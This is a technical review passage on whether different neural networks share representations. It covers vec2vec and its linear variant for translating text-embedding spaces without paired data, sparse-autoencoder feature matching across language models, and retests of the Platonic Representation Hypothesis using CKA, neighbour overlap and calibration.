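Every map between models described so far needed pairs of vectors, one from each model for the same word or text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that translates one text encoder's vectors into another's without such pairs. No text goes through both encoders during training.

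They imagine somebody who has a large stolen database of vectors from an unknown encoder. This person cannot run that encoder and knows little about the documents except that they are in English, but can run a second encoder on any text. The task is to turn each stolen vector into the one that the second encoder would have produced for the same document.

### How vec2vec learns to translate

Each encoder has an input adapter *A* and an output adapter *B*, and the two encoders share a translator *T*. All of these are small neural networks. A translation from encoder 1 to encoder 2 applies them from right to left:

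$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,\qquad R_1=B_1\circ T\circ A_1$$

$A_1$ maps a vector into a shared space, *T* processes it there, and $B_2$ maps the result into the second encoder's space. $R_1$ maps back out through the first encoder's own adapter, so it should return the original vector. $F_2$ and $R_2$ do the same for the other encoder.

There are no correct translations to learn from, so Jha and colleagues combine four indirect penalties:

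- **Adversarial loss.** Additional networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to make them fail. Other discriminators work in the shared space, where they try to tell which encoder a vector came from.
- **Reconstruction loss.** $R_1(x)$ should equal *x*.
- **Cycle-consistency loss.** Translating a vector and then translating it back, $F_2(F_1(x))$, should also return *x*.
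- **Vector space preservation.** The inner product of two texts' vectors should survive translation, so that $F_1(x_i)\cdot F_1(x_j)\approx x_i\cdot x_j$. (The paper's printed formula compares inner products from unrelated texts, apparently by mistake.)

The adversarial loss only makes the translated vectors resemble the target vectors in their overall distribution. It would be just as low if every text's vector landed where another text's belonged, and the other penalties make this less likely. In an experiment with one pair of encoders, vec2vec matched 91% of texts correctly, and removing the cycle loss, the preservation loss or the shared-space discriminators reduced this to zero.

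### Easy pairs and hard pairs

The main experiment uses five encoders that turn each text into a vector of 768 numbers. GTR is built on the language model T5, Granite on RoBERTa, and E5, GTE and Stella on BERT. For each pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages, one for each encoder. The passages came from Natural Questions, a collection of user queries with answers from Wikipedia.

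They then translated 65,536 other passages, in batches of 8,192, and compared each translation with the target encoder's true vectors for every passage in its batch. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations whose nearest true vector belongs to the right text. Mean rank is the right text's average position when the candidates are sorted from nearest to farthest, so 1 is perfect and about 4,096 is chance.

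The naive baseline leaves the vector unchanged. The second uses optimal transport, a family of methods that match one set of points to another with the least total mismatch. Its task is easier than vec2vec's because it receives the target vectors of the same texts, in shuffled order. Each cell in the table gives cosine similarity, top-1 accuracy and mean rank.

| Source → target | vec2vec | Unchanged vector | Optimal transport |
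|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.80 / 99% / 1.2 | −0.03 / 0% / 4,169 | 0.70 / 0% / 2,774 |
| GTR → GTE | 0.87 / 93% / 2.3 | 0.04 / 0% / 4,081 | 0.85 / 0% / 3,071 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.83 / 84% / 2.9 | 0.03 / 0% / 4,083 | 0.83 / 0% / 3,888 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.74 / 82% / 2.6 | 0.03 / 0% / 4,081 | 0.70 / 0% / 3,877 |
| Stella → GTE | 0.92 / 100% / 1.0 | 0.56 / 100% / 1.0 | 0.87 / 100% / 1.0 |
| GTE → E5 | 0.87 / 99% / 5.2 | 0.68 / 100% / 1.0 | 0.84 / 100% / 1.0 |

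In the last two rows, both encoders are built on BERT, and the unchanged vector already finds the right text without translation. The three BERT-based encoders probably started from the same pretrained weights and kept roughly the same axes, so their similarity is inherited, as it is among the small Llama 3 models. The evidence for convergence comes from the 14 directions between encoders built on different base models, where vec2vec's top-1 accuracy is between 82% and 100% and both baselines score zero.

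Cosine similarity is a poor guide to matching accuracy here. Vec2vec and optimal transport both reach 0.83 when translating from GTR to E5, but vec2vec ranks the right text near the top, while optimal transport does barely better than chance. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) points to the reason. An encoder's vectors have a large component in common, and their mean makes up roughly 30–70% of a vector's length. Any guess near the mean therefore scores well on cosine, including optimal transport's, which is a weighted average of candidates.

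Jha and colleagues also tried one much larger encoder, a 4-billion-parameter model built on the language model Qwen3. Top-1 accuracy was 92% from GTE to Qwen and 88% in the other direction, in smaller batches of 1,024. Training took 20 days on one A100 GPU, so they tested no other pair with Qwen. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

The translators were trained only on Natural Questions but still worked well on tweets. Top-1 accuracy among 800 tweets was at least 80% in all but one of the 14 hard directions. Among 8,192 medical records it ranged from 1% to 60%, and it was 12% or less in half of the hard directions. In four of the six easy directions, the untranslated vector found the right record more often than the translation did. Jha and colleagues see the results on unfamiliar text as a sign that vec2vec learns a translation independent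 of subject matter. The medical results support this only weakly because much of the detail was lost, although mean ranks were much better than chance and medical records may be harder to tell apart than Wikipedia passages.

The result means that a leaked database of embeddings can expose its documents even if the thief doesn't know which encoder was used. For some pairs of encoders, the translated vectors revealed information about as many as 80% of a sample of 50 Enron emails.

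### Why it matters that there were no pairs

Without pairs, a method can use only the shape of each cloud of vectors. If both clouds were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well, and nothing would show which text was which. If their shapes were very different, no map that preserves inner products could align them. So vec2vec can succeed only if the clouds have nearly the same shape and that shape is irregular enough to determine which points correspond.

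A map fitted to pairs needs much less. It may stretch the space a great deal, and it can succeed almost automatically on the texts used to fit it, as in Huang and colleagues' main steering experiment. This can't happen in vec2vec, because its training losses don't use the pairings of the test texts.

The shape of a cloud depends on the texts as well as the encoder, however, and in these experiments both sets of texts came from the same source. If one database held recipes and the other court rulings, the clouds would differ even with identical encoders. Training is also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs with different random starts reached 80% top-1 accuracy for a hard pair of encoders, compared with 14 of 15 for an easy pair. The published results are the best of several runs. If Jha and colleagues chose the best run by its accuracy on paired texts, that choice used a little information about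 the pairing, though far too little to build a translation from. A failure without pairs is also weak evidence against shared structure, since 3 runs on the hard pair found it and the other 12 did not.

### A rotation is nearly enough

Vec2vec's networks can bend a space in complicated ways, so its success leaves open how simple the relation between two encoders is. Dar's version allows only a linear map that is close to a rotation. It begins by subtracting each encoder's mean vector and scaling all the vectors to length 1. It then sorts each encoder's texts into 20 clusters and computes a table of cosines between the cluster centres, $S^A$ for one encoder and $S^B$ for the other. The clusters have no labels, so the method looks for the pairing π that makes the two tables agree best:

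$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

The method is much like RSA in reverse, because it uses the agreement between the tables to find the pairing. Twenty clusters can be paired in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways, so Dar uses an approximate search and repeats the procedure 30 times with new clusters.

Dar then uses the matched centres as landmarks and describes each text by its cosines to all of them. Texts with similar descriptions in the two spaces form rough pairs. Dar fits a rotation to these pairs, applies it, looks for closer pairs, and repeats.

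On Natural Questions, the linear method's top-1 accuracy was between 96% and 100% in all 20 directions among the five encoders, and its mean rank never exceeded 1.10. From E5 to GTR, it reached 96%, compared with 82% for vec2vec. It used about 26,000 texts per encoder and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. The only difficult pair was GTR and GTE, for which Dar had to raise the number of clusters to 30. The failed runs on that pair still matched about 90% of texts correctly.

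So most of what these encoders share can be recovered by rotating one space onto the other, with little stretching and no nonlinear distortion. This agrees with what Murphy and Brostow found for word directions in language models, though they had matched pairs.

The spaces still differ substantially. With the common mean removed, the average cosine between a moved vector and its true target was only 0.49 to 0.60 for the hard pairs and 0.61 to 0.71 for the easy ones. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is easily high enough to pick one text out of 8,192. But a cosine of 0.5 is also an angle of 60 degrees, with only a quarter of the moved vector's squared length along the target. Two encoders' spaces can therefore be similar enough to identify every text but still differ on finer distinctions, such as which of two similar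 texts is kinder.

### Matching learned features

Another approach breaks hidden states into parts and asks whether two models have the same parts. Single neurons are not much use for this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state *x* as a longer list *h* in which most entries are zero, then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

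$$h=\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W'h$$

Here σ is a function that sets many entries to zero, and training makes $\hat{x}$ close to *x* while keeping *h* sparse. Each entry of *h* is called a feature. Ideally, a feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as names of months. The matching column of $W'$ gives the feature's direction in the model's space. For Gemma 2 2B, a typical sparse autoencoder turns 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features.

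Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features from two models by running the same text through both, usually 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own, then tested whether the directions of the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models.

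Between the two stages, they discarded all but about 10–30% of the pairs. They removed features that responded mainly to tokens such as punctuation and spaces, pairs with no shared word among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner.

For the second stage, they used RSA and SVCCA. SVCCA reduces each table of directions to its main components, finds the linear combinations of the two sets that correlate best, and averages those correlations. As a baseline, they randomly re-paired the same features and computed the scores again. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for the shuffled pairs. RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

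The two scores differ so much because SVCCA, like a fitted linear map, ignores uneven stretching. The models seem to share a good deal of information about how features are related, but the distances between features agree only weakly across models. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layer did not match significantly. Lan and colleagues suggest that early layers have few meaningful features and that late ones may be too specialised.

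They also tested groups of features that respond to words from one category. The table gives SVCCA for two pairs of middle layers.

| Category | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Shuffling partners within a category gave scores between 0.05 and 0.17. Beating this baseline depends on relations inside the category, so a model that only separates emotion words from calendar words would fail. Only the countries category in Gemma was not significant (*p* = 0.07). Emotions scored well in both columns, but from just 24 and 35 pairs of features. The order of the categories changes so much between the columns that it probably isn't a general ranking.

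However, the models in each of the study's pairs are related. They come from the same family and share a tokenizer, which is required to pair features token by token.

### How much depends on the autoencoder

The features an autoencoder finds depend on its own training as well as the model's. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights. In one test on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the 131,000 features appeared in both runs. The widely used TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, was less consistent across runs than an older design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's space, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

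Lan and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they trained two autoencoders on the same Pythia model from different random starts, matching layers had an average SVCCA of 0.376. That is lower than the 0.70 between two different Gemma models, although a model is presumably at least as similar to itself as to another model. Their own autoencoders were trained on 100 million tokens, while some of the published ones they used were trained on 8 billion, which may explain part of the gap. A low score between two models can come from poor autoencoders, and an unmatched feature may have an equivalent in the other model that that model's autoencoder did not learn.

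The method alone does not explain the matches, though. Lan and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a Pythia model whose weights, apart from the embeddings, were random. When they compared these autoencoders with ones from the trained model, the scores were very low and only about 1% of the pairs survived the filters.

### One set of features for several families

Newer work avoids matching by training one autoencoder for several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models of about a billion parameters each, which come from four developers and use four tokenizers. To compare the models, it splits each text at points where all four tokenizers have a boundary. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to be the same in all four.

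The shared features explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' hidden states on average, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders trained separately for each model. When the 128 strongest features for a token were selected independently in each model, about 59 were the same in all four. The median correlation between a feature's activations in two models was about 0.79, 1.8 times that for separately trained autoencoders whose features were matched afterwards. Separate training may therefore explain much of the disagreement in earlier studies.

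But the training also rewards agreement directly. It makes the models choose features jointly half of the time, and it penalises the system when one model's features fail to reconstruct another model's hidden state. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a harder test. They froze the features, attached a model that had not been used to learn them, and trained only that model's encoder and decoder. Models added in this way reached 98% of the reconstruction quality of their own dedicated autoencoders, and their activations correlated with the others' as strongly as before. This is good evidence that the features fit more than the models they were built for, but the method still needs the same texts in every model, which vec2vec does not.

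*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method. It maps four models' hidden states into a common space, then trains one autoencoder there. For the same input, two models share about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap is just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the autoencoder.

Ognev and colleagues also looked for features that represent particular concepts. They took 13 families of concepts from earlier research and kept a feature only if it responded in all four models and passed a check on new text. Most candidates failed, but those that passed included features for both ends of a scale from positive to negative, the kind of attribute that matters for carry-over.

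Features that respond to the same things in different models can still play different roles. Scores for how well a written description fits a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for the feature's effect on the output correlated at only 0.48. As with probes and steering vectors, models are more similar in how they detect a concept than in how they use it.

### Retrieval encoders and unmatched features

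The vec2vec experiments used text encoders, not chat models. Developers trained these encoders to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, often so that a question's vector is close to its answer's, and probably used much of the same public data. That training comes close to rewarding a common arrangement of texts. A chat model learns to predict tokens and then to follow instructions, and neither task directly requires the distance between two hidden states to reflect how similar two texts are. Even the Qwen encoder, which began as a language model, was trained further to embed text before Jha and colleagues tested it.

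The feature studies do use ordinary language models, but the strongest matches are among features that survived a selection. When Lan and colleagues keep 20% of their pairs, a high score describes only those pairs, and any differences between the models could be entirely in the other 80%. Matches may be especially doubtful for rare words. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, find that the representations of language models and text encoders match more closely for frequent words than for rare ones, which they attribute to a shortage of training examples. Two models' representations may well match less closely for *magnanimous* and *churlish* than for *kind* and *cruel*.

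## The Platonic representation hypothesis and its retests

The vec2vec and autoencoder experiments compare text models with other text models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a broader claim that also covers image models, and offered an explanation of why separately trained networks would agree. They wrote that networks with different training data and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". Four papers from 2026 repeat or reanalyse their main experiment and disagree about how much of this claim the experiment supports.

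### The claim and its proposed causes

In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see only the shadows that things cast on a wall. Huh and colleagues treat images and sentences as such shadows, and hypothesize that a model trained on enough of either will recover the same statistics of the world behind them. Their position paper combines a survey of earlier results with some new experiments and theory.

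Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. First, every task a model has to perform rules out some ways of arranging its inputs, so fewer arrangements work for a thousand tasks than for ten. Predicting the next word in varied text counts as many tasks at once. Second, large networks are more likely to reach the best arrangement for a training objective, if there is one. Small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different substitutes. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, even though a large network could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency gets stronger with size.

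All three are reasons to expect fewer possible solutions as models grow. They don't show that only one solution will remain, or that the remaining solution is a model of reality and not just of the training data. Two language models trained on the same web pages could converge on the statistics of those pages, including any errors in them.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence can be proved. The world is a series of separate events, and every event has exactly one picture and one sentence that go with it. A model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If it does this as well as possible, the inner product of two observations' vectors equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

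$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

Here $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together. If thunder occurs near lightning eight times as often as expected by chance, the logarithm is about 2.1. Since pictures and sentences match events one to one, two pictures have the same ratio as the two matching sentences. An image model and a text model would therefore end up with the same table of inner products.

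Something like this seems to happen with colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near one another in photographs, and compared the result with the arrangement in language models. Both roughly reproduced a colour space designed to match the differences people see.

But a real caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They expect two models to agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. They also exclude narrow systems, such as one that predicts protein structures, and mention that researchers may be causing some of the convergence by trying to build human-like systems.

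Two philosophical objections concern the word "reality". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events, is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection is stronger against the slogan than against the idealised world, where the endpoint is a particular table of inner products. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. A vector might correlate equally well with dogs and with the kind of photograph people take of dogs, and measures of similarity can't determine which of the two it represents. Carry-over doesn't depend on the answer, because it only requires that two models' relations among items resemble the ones people report.

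### The test on 1,024 captions

For the main experiment, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. An image model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model turned each caption into a vector by averaging its hidden states over all tokens. They treated each picture and its caption as the same item, measured neighbour overlap with *k* = 10 for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest score.

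The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The overlap between their neighbours and those of the image models rose roughly linearly with how well they predicted text. It reached 0.16, meaning that two models shared about 1.6 of ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap from full overlap is noise or a real difference.

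More detailed captions increased the overlap, as expected if missing information causes part of the gap. Language models whose neighbours more closely matched those of DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. This is weak evidence that the alignment itself is useful, since larger language models tend to do better on most tests anyway.

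Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind of data. They switched to neighbour overlap because CKA also counts how similar a model makes unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. In a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. So although the hypothesis is about a whole model of reality, the evidence for it from comparing images and text was always mainly about neighbours.

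"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 image tasks were more alike in which photographs they represented as similar, while weaker models differed from one another in various ways.

### Why wide and deep models score high by chance

Gröger and colleagues showed that several similarity scores rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of dimensions *d* in a model's vectors. Suppose that two models' vectors for *n* items are unrelated random numbers. The numerator of CKA is built from the covariances between the two models' dimensions, and for random data of unit variance the squares of these covariances add up, on average, to

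$$\frac{d_A\,d_B}{n-1}$$

This is large when the vectors are long and the items few. CKA also divides by the size of each model's own table, which leaves a chance score of order *d*/*n* as long as *d* is small compared with *n*. For normally distributed random numbers, one can work out the approximate value for any width:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_A}{n+d_A}\cdot\frac{d_B}{n+d_B}}$$

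With 1,024 items, an image model with 768 dimensions and a language model with 4,096 would score about 0.59 even if they were unrelated. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance score is usually lower, but it still tends to rise with width.

In a space with many more dimensions than items, random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so each item is similar only to itself. The tables of inner products for two such spaces then both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts the matching diagonals as agreement even though the vectors are random. RSA leaves the diagonal out, and in simulations by Gröger and colleagues its chance level stayed near zero. The RSA scores that Lee and colleagues found for token embeddings therefore don't have this problem.

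Neighbour overlap has almost no problem with width either, since its chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1), about 0.01 here, doesn't depend on *d*.

Depth is the other reason. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 40 layers have 1,600. Whoever keeps only the best score has more chances of a lucky one with the deeper models. If the chance scores have mean μ and a spread of about σ, the expected maximum over *M* pairs of layers is at most

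$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant *C*. The growth is slow, but deep models are usually wide as well, so the two effects add up.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and again keep the maximum. They use the same shuffle for all layers and repeat the whole procedure several hundred times. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated data exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

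$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A perfect score stays at 1, and anything below the threshold becomes 0. With a threshold of 0.8, a raw CKA of 0.85 would shrink to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.02, a neighbour overlap of 0.16 would shrink only to about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment with 204 pairs of models, each consisting of an image model and a language model. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the image models, before and after calibration.

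| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These numbers measure how similarity changes with capability, not how similar the models are. All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than shuffled ones by both kinds of measure. Calibration removed most of the increase with capability in the global measures, which use the distances among all items.

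A correlation of 0.45 remained, although it rests on only a dozen language models and could be due to a few of them. The result also depends on the choice of models. The RV coefficient is identical to linear CKA on centred data, but Gröger and colleagues computed it for a subset of 48 pairs, and there the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a form of CKA that gives weight only to items very close to each other. It showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to place the same items near each other but at different distances. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which capable networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared geometry. Comparisons of language models with video models gave a similar result, but neighbour overlap increased with the language model's capability only for the two larger video models.

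### What happens with a million pairs

A caption's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 are not necessarily very close to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that in the language model OpenLLaMA, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour was 0.50 among 1,024 captions and 0.76 among a million. For pictures in DINOv2, searching the larger set raised the average from 0.80 to 0.91.

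Two models' nearest neighbours can easily match in a small collection because there are few candidates. If the collection contains only two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a large collection, a car may have different but reasonable nearest neighbours in the two models. Its neighbour in the image model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while its neighbour in the language model may be a caption that mentions the same make.

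Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but enlarged the collection they searched for neighbours. With *k* = 10, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to filter out, such as slightly different crops of the same picture.

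The overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew when *k* was kept at one hundredth of the collection's size. Ten neighbours among 1,024 is also about one hundredth. Koepke and colleagues therefore conclude that the original test measured agreement about broad categories, and that the neighbourhoods Gröger and colleagues called local were not very local.

An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million pairs is still more than ten thousand times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues don't think this supports the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same representation would agree at every scale. Their argument seems right against the claim that models are arriving at one shared representation, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that image and language models have learned some of the same structure.

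Among a million pairs, stronger language models also no longer had clearly more overlap with DINOv2 at *k* = 10, though the trend returned when *k* was one hundredth of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, many of them newer, on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line to the older models' scores and used it to predict the newer models' overlap. When they measured capability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average overlap ($R^2$ between −1.75 and −0.58). When they used two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued ($R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49).

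This test varied only the language models, comparing them with four sizes of DINOv2. The levelling off could therefore come partly from the image models, and improving both kinds of model together might give a different result.

Part of the drop in overlap comes from how overlap is measured. When Koepke and colleagues added several generated captions for each picture, or several pictures for each caption, the overlap fell because the extra items took up places among the nearest neighbours. They treat this as a flaw in the test rather than evidence against shared structure.

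To look beyond neighbours, they used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and had Gemini write captions of different lengths. Longer captions made the language and image models more similar, but the gains stopped at about 100 to 250 words. Measured by RSA over all photographs, agreement between a language model and an image model was only 51–58% of that between two image models. Measured by CKA, it was 83–92%.

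CKA is higher because a few large components dominate it, which is the weakness described earlier. When the researchers reduced both models to their three main components, which carried 80% of the CKA weight, the RSA between pictures and captions was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the remaining components. Adding these also brought each model steadily closer to its own full representation, so they weren't noise. Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to animals with different *Umwelten*, a biologist's word for the world as a species perceives it.

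### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared measures that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. Either difference could explain why CKA loses its trend and neighbour overlap doesn't. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two differences with a measure that is global but ignores the size of distances.

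The measure used by You and colleagues compares two minimum spanning trees, one built from the image model and one from the language model. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items in a collection. It can be built by linking the closest pair of items, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair already connected through other items. A tree over *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the measure is the share of links that the two trees have in common. For unrelated trees, the expected share is 2/*n*, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items.

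They then add a penalty for differences in distance. Each shared link between items *i* and *j* counts with the weight

$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D^A_{ij}-\log D^B_{ij}|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D^A$ and $D^B$ are the two models' distances on a common scale. This τ has nothing to do with the threshold in calibration. It sets how strict the comparison is, and a small τ is strict. The same weights can be applied to shared neighbours, so each of the two measures, local and global, has a version with distances and one without.

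After calibration, the models agreed well above chance on both neighbours and trees, and this agreement generally grew with their capability. The more strictly You and colleagues compared distances, the weaker the agreement became for both, and the less it grew with capability. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, at both scales, but much less on how far apart the items are.

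The strict settings, however, require two models' distances to match almost exactly. The values of τ were 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. If two models' distances for a link differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 and less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.0001, even a 0.01% difference removes almost two thirds of the weight. Two training runs of the same network would probably fail that test, so a flat trend there means little, and the gradual weakening at milder settings is better evidence.

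The trees also reflect less global structure than they seem to. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise one could shorten the tree by adding that link and removing a longer one. Each such link can serve at most two items, so nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of any tree. In the image-language pairs that Shi and colleagues studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. There were more of the remaining shared links than chance would give, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that they increased with model size.

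This weakens the evidence for global convergence. It does not weaken the comparison between relations and distances, because You and colleagues find the same pattern with ordinary neighbours.

### Why global convergence is still open

Shi and colleagues explain much of the disagreement using the order of strength described at the start of this report, in which agreement on all distances implies agreement on neighbours but not the reverse. The Platonic hypothesis belongs at the top of this order, since the learners in its idealised world agree on all distances, but its main evidence, neighbour overlap, is near the bottom. Agreement on spanning trees is on a separate branch, because it neither implies agreement on neighbour sets nor follows from it.

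Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration has ruled out global convergence. In the LLaMA-1 family, the trend of CKA with model size was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. Taken at face value, the second figure would mean that larger LLaMA models are less like image models than smaller ones are. They could predict the drop from each model's features alone, which suggests that it has more to do with the calibration than with how well the models match. LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, so both figures depend on very few language models.

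The problem comes from taking the maximum over layers. The chance level of CKA rises with a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its vectors vary appreciably. When researchers shuffle the captions and keep the highest score across layers, a layer with a high effective dimension can set the threshold for the whole model, even if the real match is best in another layer. If a small and a large model both have a raw CKA of 0.5, but their thresholds are 0.3 and 0.4, their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.17, so similarity seems to fall with size.

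Shi and colleagues therefore tried calibrating fixed layers instead of the maximum. At the middle and last layers, the trend of calibrated CKA with language-model size kept its sign, so the result of Gröger and colleagues depends on how they combined the layers. This doesn't prove global convergence, because the trend can still be weak and researchers have to choose which layers to use. Shi and colleagues consider the question open.

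They also attribute at least part of the fall in overlap in larger collections to a change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. In their own tests, as in those of Koepke and colleagues, overlap stayed nearly stable when *k*, the number of neighbours compared, was a fixed share of the collection. The two groups agree on these facts but interpret them differently. Koepke and colleagues treat the loss of agreement at short distances as the evidence against a shared representation.

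Shi and colleagues conjecture that, as a collection grows and *k* stays fixed, the overlap between two models should approach 1 if their spaces match up to a local change of scale. If the relation between the spaces is smooth but stretches some directions more than others, the overlap should settle somewhere between 0 and 1. It should go to 0 if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. Pictures and captions plausibly belong to the last case, since two people can describe very different photographs in almost the same words.

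Shi and colleagues also used a simplified mathematical model to study what separately trained models can be expected to share. Two learners with different training objectives agreed on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves, because they expressed the same learned relation through different increasing functions. This makes the argument from the idealised world less general, since agreement on the full table of inner products would require objectives of the same kind. Experiments on trained networks outside the mathematical model's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions.

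### What this means for pairs of language models

Most of these tests compare a language model with an image model, so they can lead us to underestimate or overestimate how similar two language models are. A caption omits much of what a picture shows, whereas two language models can read the same text. The poor match between captions and pictures in large collections therefore doesn't imply that language models match poorly with one another. But close agreement between two language models may come partly from shared training text.

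Another limitation of the trends is that they show only whether similarity increases as models become more capable. To apply a finding about one language model to another, we need to know how similar those two models are for the kind of items in question. A correlation of 0.84 between capability and neighbour overlap is compatible with an overlap of only 0.16.

Koepke and colleagues also compared models within one kind of data, as a control for their tests on larger collections. The pairs included the 3-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, and DINOv2 with the image half of CLIP. In collections of 1 million and 15 million items, these pairs kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62, while pairs of an image model and a language model fell almost to zero. A larger collection evidently doesn't eliminate all agreement. If the conjecture by Shi and colleagues is right, this is roughly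 the pattern to expect from two spaces that are related smoothly but unevenly. However, the two OpenLLaMA models come from the same project, so their overlap is weak evidence of agreement between models from different developers.

Koepke and colleagues compared six language models across families, using captions that Gemini had written for ImageNet photographs. Within each class, they compared how the models ordered all pairs of captions by distance. A class might contain only photographs of one breed of dog, so separating dogs from cars wouldn't help. The RSA within classes was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the researchers went from a few main components to the full representation, agreement declined between image and language models, but not between models of the same kind.

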